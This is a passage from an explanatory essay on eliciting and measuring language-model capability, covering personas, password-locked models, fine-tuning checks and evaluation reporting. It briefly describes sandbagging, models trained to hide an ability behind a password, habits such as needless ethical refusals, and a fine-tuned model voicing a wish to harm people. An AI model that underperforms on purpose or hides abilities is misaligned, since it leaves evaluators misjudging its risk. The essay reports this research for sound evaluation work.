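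That example looks like an improvement, and the marks for depth rose in seven of the eight models, though by only a point out of 100 for Llama-3.3-70B and not at all for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The effect on correctness depended on the grading model, and it changed sign when Ji and colleagues used models from other companies instead. In every model, the role lowered the share of answers that met all the explicit constraints, such as a word count or a required phrase, by 17 to 30 percentage points. This drop was easier to measure because a program could check the constraints.

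An expert role therefore seems to change how the model interprets the request. For example, a model told it is a data scientist discusses methods because a data scientist's answer should. This can be useful, but it is closer to specifying the task than to bringing out more skill, and a grader who rewards specialist vocabulary could easily confuse the two.

### One trained character

Post-training may explain why personas can lower a score but seldom raise it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters while it learns to predict text, and that post-training then refines one of them, called the Assistant. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas and janus. On this account, chatbot users are mostly talking to the Assistant, a character that training has made knowledgeable and helpful.

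In one version of the account, post-training gives the model evidence about who is writing. Each time training rewards a good answer, the model shifts towards the kinds of author who would have given it. Marks and colleagues give the example of code, where post-training may draw out an ability the base model already had but often didn't use.

In the two-author example, a term six times likelier to come from an expert raised the expected accuracy from 50% to 70%. Suppose that post-training raises the starting chance of an expert from 20% to 98%. The expected accuracy is now

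0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.89

The same expert cue raises the odds from 49:1 to 294:1 but raises accuracy by less than one point, to 89.8%. Because accuracy is capped at 90%, no expert cue can add more than one point.

Cues that suggest a novice can change accuracy much more. A cue that is six times more likely to come from a novice than from an expert lowers accuracy by about 4.5 points. A cue that is 98 times more likely to come from a novice, as a claim to be a toddler might be, lowers the odds that the author is an expert to 1 to 2 and lowers accuracy to about 57%.

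This fits the asymmetry in the Wharton results and the suspicion that the "very intelligent assistant" prompt had already produced any gain an expert persona could give. It doesn't explain why expert personas lowered MMLU scores or why Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer.

### Implied ignorance or obedience

A simpler explanation is that the models were following instructions. Developers train assistants to do what users ask, and "You are a 4-year-old toddler" can be read as a request to answer like one. An ordinary chess player can play badly when told to, but can't play like a grandmaster when told to. Obedience would therefore produce the same asymmetry, even if the model inferred nothing about who is writing. The system prompt in the Wharton study also told the models to follow instructions directly.

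The persona selection model is compatible with this too. Marks and colleagues contrast a child who bullies with a child who plays a bully in a school play. Similarly, the Assistant may remain the author while playing a toddler.

To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter could signal a low level of knowledge without asking the model to adopt it. If accuracy still fell, obedience couldn't fully explain the drop. The Codex experiment did this with buggy examples, and telling the model to write correct code barely helped, but Codex had not been trained as an assistant. *Who's Asking?* (2025) comes closer to this test with post-trained models, because its prompts describe the person asking the question and don't change the model's role. On a set of biomedical questions, a description unrelated to the topic lowered accuracy by up to 55% of its original value, whereas a related one raised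 accuracy for almost all the models. The models hadn't been told to act ignorant, but the unrelated details may have distracted them or led them to tailor their answers to the reader.

The model's mistakes are another clue. A model that writes as a novice should make typical novice mistakes on the questions novices find hard, while a model that is pretending might get questions wrong at random or produce a caricature. *SWIM* (2026) compared essays by weak student writers with imitations by a Claude model. The imitations look more like caricature. They had about the right number of grammatical errors, but too many of these were misspellings and wrong capitals, and the sentences were much simpler than the students'. Base models may do somewhat better. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), they reproduce many typical human misconceptions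 and faulty methods, though usually less often than people do.

In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) gave six models the reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11 had taken. They told each model to answer as a typical fifth-grader who "may not always answer correctly". The pupils in the comparison group got 68.7% right, while GPT-5.4 got 97.4% and Gemini 3.7 Flash got 98.5%. The study's data could also be used to compare mistakes question by question.

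This result fits neither explanation well. A model that inferred the author was ten years old should have scored closer to 69%, and a model that was following an instruction should have made some deliberate mistakes. When Balog and Bakken asked two of the models to act as a below-average pupil, one largely ignored the request.

The models' few mistakes did not closely follow the children's. Question difficulty correlated at 0.90 between two groups of real pupils, but only at 0.24 to 0.33 between the pupils and the models playing pupils. Random guessing matched the pupils better, at 0.41, probably because questions with several boxes to tick are harder than true-or-false questions for guessers and children alike. The models' low correlations are weak evidence of pretence, though, because a model that gets 97% of questions right makes too few mistakes to reveal much of a pattern.

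A better test would use a case where the persona does lower accuracy, such as o4-mini playing a layperson on GPQA, and compare the wrong options the model chooses with those real laypeople choose. It would also try to convey the same lack of knowledge through the style of the surrounding text, without "You are" in the prompt.

### How far the persona selection model reaches

Most of Marks and colleagues' evidence concerns character rather than skill. For example, training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people, apparently because both suggest a malicious author. Other researchers found an internal direction that separates Assistant-like characters from the rest, and it was already present in the base models. This supports the idea that post-training selects from existing characters, but it doesn't show how well the selected character solves physics problems.

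Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains. In one experiment, a user's message promised a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails, and stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though it was supposed to be writing as the user, not the Assistant. Its base model typically gave each result about half the probability across many versions of the experiment, so post-training had also changed how the model wrote the user's lines. Marks and colleagues also cite a study in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles during later training, rather than just drawing on an ability they already had.

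In its summary, *The persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that the account captures an important part of how assistants behave now, but less confident that it will continue to. Developers greatly increased post-training during 2025 and expect to keep increasing it. The more a model learns in post-training, the less its behaviour has to resemble that of any character in its original training text. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the account predicting behaviour less well over that year, but they think it could become much less useful.

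## What a test score shows about a model's capability

Expert personas seldom raise an assistant's score, but the score may still be well below what the model can do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For translating single French words, a prompt that asks for a professional translator's work is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary isn't.

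Success is therefore stronger evidence than failure. When a model does badly, another prompt might have worked, and nobody can try them all. Doing well on a fair set of questions under one reasonable prompt shows that the model has the capability, however often it fails under other prompts, unless it guessed or had seen the answers in training. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, advises testers who suspect memorisation to collect specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotations from a known solution, before they discard a high score.

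### Food at the end of the maze

In the essay for Conjecture, janus argued that the usual benchmarks suit an older kind of model, trained on questions paired with correct answers, whereas GPT-3 learned only to continue text. Solved examples in GPT-3's prompt can help, but another prompt might work better, and the model may have knowledge that neither prompt brings out. janus concluded that we can't expect any benchmark of a model's outputs to measure the upper limit of its abilities.

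janus took part of this argument from the blogger nostalgebraist. To find out whether a mouse can solve a maze, a researcher puts food at the end, and the mouse then has a reason to use whatever ability it has. nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, called this "ecological evaluation" and complained that prompting a base model offers nothing like it, since the model's training gives it no reason to prefer right answers. nostalgebraist compared the published tests of GPT-3 to giving an IQ test to a brilliant alien who is very drunk and playing eight games of chess, then reporting that its IQ is about 100.

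The post's main evidence is a comparison of GPT-3 with BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. Researchers had fine-tuned BERT-Large (trained it further) on examples of each task, while GPT-3 only had examples in its prompt. The two did about equally well on most tasks. Either GPT-3 could do much more than its scores suggested, or its extra size had improved it very little, and nostalgebraist thought nobody knew which. A later note in the post corrects this. P-tuning, which trains a set of numbers that stand in for the prompt, had already made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size, although nostalgebraist knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

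Unclear prompts can also make progress look too fast. A larger model may score better only because it is better at guessing which task the tester means, though people tend to attribute the higher score to skill at the task. nostalgebraist expected both abilities to improve with size, so a single prompt would underestimate each model's skill and overestimate the difference between them.

These arguments show that a score can fall short of a model's ability, but not by how much. They are also about base models. Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems and the training program rewards correct answers. Because this rewards the model for using the ability it has, nostalgebraist's complaint should be much weaker for maths and programming problems like those in the training.

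A test score can understate a model's capability because training also gives the model habits that suit the product better than the test. METR lists several, including refusing on ethical grounds, waiting for approval, and doing part of a task and suggesting that someone else finish it. In the tests for METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), GPT-5 had no user to report to, but it ended many runs with a report to one anyway, offering for example to save its changes. A model that understands it is being tested might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

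### Questions the model never attempted

Reynolds and McDonell noticed that GPT-3's worst translation failures weren't attempts at translation. They recommended that benchmarks report scores both with and without such non-attempts. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions right and doesn't attempt 40. Its score is 30% overall and 50% on the 60 questions it attempted. A large difference between the two scores suggests that the prompt, or a tendency to refuse, is causing some of the failures.

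The 50% is an estimate of the model's capability only if the skipped questions were about as hard for it as the ones it answered. It may have skipped the ones it couldn't do. Without that assumption, the tester knows only that the model would score between 30% and 70% under a prompt that got it to attempt every question without changing its other answers.

METR applies a similar idea to what its guidelines call spurious failures, which are those with an easy, general fix. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, or a model that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of its budget left. Testers may fix the problem and run the task again, or count the run as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, the failure still counts, unless the tester has found a remedy while working on a separate set of tasks.

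This could let testers excuse too many failures, so METR sets conditions for blaming a failure on the model's habits. An attentive person without specialist knowledge must be able to spot and correct the mistake, and the model must make it repeatedly and in the same direction. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation that followed them.

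### Varying the prompt and checking the scoring

A tester can also run the same questions under several prompts and report the spread of the scores. A wide spread can come from the scoring method as well as from the effect of wording on the model's ability to answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of it comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 differently worded prompts. On multiple-choice questions, one common scoring method compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, without letting it write an answer. Under this method, Gemma-2, a small open model, had an accuracy between 25% and 90% on school science questions depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points.

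Hua and colleagues then let the models write their answers and had another model judge whether each one matched the correct answer. Gemma-2's standard deviation fell to half a point. (The paper gives the remaining range as 17 points, but 12 scores with that range can't have such a small standard deviation, so 1.7 points is more likely.)

They also measured how similar the models' rankings were across prompts, where 1 means the same order under every prompt. People marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts.

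| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, scored by rule | Ranking agreement, judged by a model | Questions with the same human verdict under all 12 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

On MATH, the choice of scoring made no difference, which supports the explanation, because that benchmark's scoring program already recognises different ways of writing the same answer. But on GPQA Diamond, the wording still changed whether Gemma-2 was right on nearly half the questions, even when people marked the answers. These changes can largely cancel out in the average, so a stable average doesn't mean that the model gets the same questions right with each wording. This matters to a tester who wants to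 know whether the model can solve a particular problem.

All 12 prompts asked for the same task in different words, and the study didn't set out to make any of them suggest a weak writer, so it is evidence about wording and format, not about implied authors. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) examines how parts of the prompt combine to influence the output, rather than just comparing answers. Across 50 open models and five prompt templates, its measure agreed well with the consistency of the answers and also detected finer differences.

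### Working and tools

Some test formats don't let a model reason before it answers. GPT-3 scored barely above chance on parts of MMLU, and Reynolds and McDonell suspected that this was partly because it had to give the answer in its first token. They warned that the reasoning has to come before the answer, since a model that has already given an answer may justify it in the rest of the text. For longer tasks, METR's guidelines require that a model at least be able to reason in writing, use a command line and keep track of a task that exceeds the amount of text it can take in.

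Beyond that minimum, more elaborate set-ups may add little. METR rates models by their time horizon, the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. It compared its own general-purpose set-ups with Claude Code and Codex, coding tools with much longer prompts that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. METR then recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data to see how far chance could explain the differences. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple set-up in 50.7% of the resamples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's set-up in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

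Raising Claude Code's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary result. METR's researcher still thought that small changes, such as a prompt that discourages the model from giving up early, could help moderately. The scoring program had also rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

### Fine-tuning as a check

If a tester can't find a good prompt, a little further training may bring out the ability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common methods. One is to prompt a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse. This is convenient because the same model can be used for many tests. The other is to fine-tune the model for the task being tested.

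Fabien Roger, who repeated janus's list-sorting test, conjectured that fine-tuning beats elaborate prompting even with only about as many examples as a person would need to understand the task. He expected this to hold even when elaborate prompting beats putting the same examples in the prompt. Roger asked for counterexamples, so this was more a hypothesis to test than a result.

The password-locked models give some support to the claim about fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, deliberately building in the behaviour that step 2 of the argument describes. On tasks with long answers, such as programs and solutions to maths problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability without the password. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps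 because a one-letter answer carries so little information. When many of the demonstrations were wrong, the models did not recover their full ability, however many demonstrations they were trained on.

Abilities that stay hidden for natural reasons may be harder to recover. In a toy experiment, recovering an ability took two to four times as much data when models had learned to hide it from the start of training as when they learned to hide it later. The study also can't show whether fine-tuning works better than prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues say their models are poorly suited to testing prompts because they made no special effort to make the models resist clever ones.

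Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations can move a model away from weak work without anyone finding the right prompt. This suggests that step 4 of the argument is too strong, and that a tester does not always need a prompt that implies a competent author.

The obvious objection is that fine-tuning may teach the ability instead of revealing it. A model's score before training doesn't settle this, since a hidden ability and a missing one can look the same. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much useful information the model takes in during training. For each example, they record the loss on the correct answer before the model has trained on it. They subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples, and add up the differences:

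excess description length = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final average loss)

Suppose the loss on a yes-or-no task starts at 1 bit per answer and ends at 0.1. If it drops to 0.1 after one example, the excess over the final loss, summed across examples, is 0.9 bits. If it falls steadily over 100 examples, the sum is about 45 bits. The first model probably only needed to identify the task, while the second seems to have learned how to do it. A model can also improve quickly at the start just by learning the format of the answers, so this test is imperfect.

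*Bits That Count* applied this measure to several families of models and found that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one, and that a single example is often enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limited how many parameters could change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. The pattern also held for reasoning models, so this check is still useful after a model has been trained to reason.

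### Choosing the best prompt by luck

Trying many prompts and keeping the highest score leads to the opposite error. Suppose a tester writes 20 prompts, the model's true accuracy is 50% under every one of them, and the tester scores each on 100 questions. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 such scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the true value, which comes to 59%. The tester would report a gain of 9 points from a prompt that does nothing. With 1,000 questions the best score would be about 53%. If all the prompts use the same questions, their errors partly coincide and the inflation is smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

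The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and score it on another. In this example, the winning prompt would fall back to about 50% on the second set. In METR's example protocol (2024), testers improve their set-up on development tasks and take the final score from separate test tasks. A much higher score on the development tasks suggests that the set-up fits those tasks too closely.

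A score can be biased even when the questions are new. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a person who keeps improving a prompt puts their own knowledge of language and the task into it, so the score partly measures that person's knowledge. Comparisons between models are also unfair if the tester spends a week on one model's prompt and an hour on the other's.

### What researchers and evaluators report

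A reader can allow for these problems only if the researchers describe their set-up, and many don't. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluate language models. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test. Among papers on reasoning models, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts stated whether reasoning was switched on. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested.

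The researchers often tested models that were well behind the best available at the time. On Epoch AI's capability index, which is set so that GPT-5 scores 150, the median gap was 10.45 points, about a third more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates. In the 746 papers that stated a date and used a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't repeat any of the tests with better models or set-ups, so their study doesn't show how many of the papers' conclusions would change. They propose a 13-item checklist for reporting the model and the set-up.

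Organisations that test for dangerous abilities pay more attention to elicitation, because underestimating a model's abilities could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities, with methods that range from carefully written prompts to external tools. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most capable models to minimise the risk of under-elicitation, and to put as much effort into elicitation as potential misusers realistically could.

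Outside testers can't always check for themselves whether a test score shows a model's full capability. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR based its judgement of the risk partly on its own results and partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation and the capabilities to expect.

### How much effort a claim covers

Since nobody can try every prompt, a claim about the best a model can do has a fixed meaning only if the tester states how much effort it covers. METR aims to measure what "moderate amounts of elicitation effort" could reach, and its protocol has testers consider whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the result. Proving that a model can't do something is nearly impossible. Another team can check a more specific claim, such as "the model solved fewer than 10% of these tasks with the best of 20 prompts, a command line, 8 million tokens per task and fine-tuning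 on 100 examples", and can then extend it by trying harder.

How much effort a tester should make depends on who will be able to use the model. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition covers what people could get the model to do through prompts alone. That may be enough for a model that the public can reach only through a chat service, as long as nobody steals its parameters. If the developer publishes the parameters, anyone with a few good examples can fine-tune the model, so the tester has to fine-tune it too.
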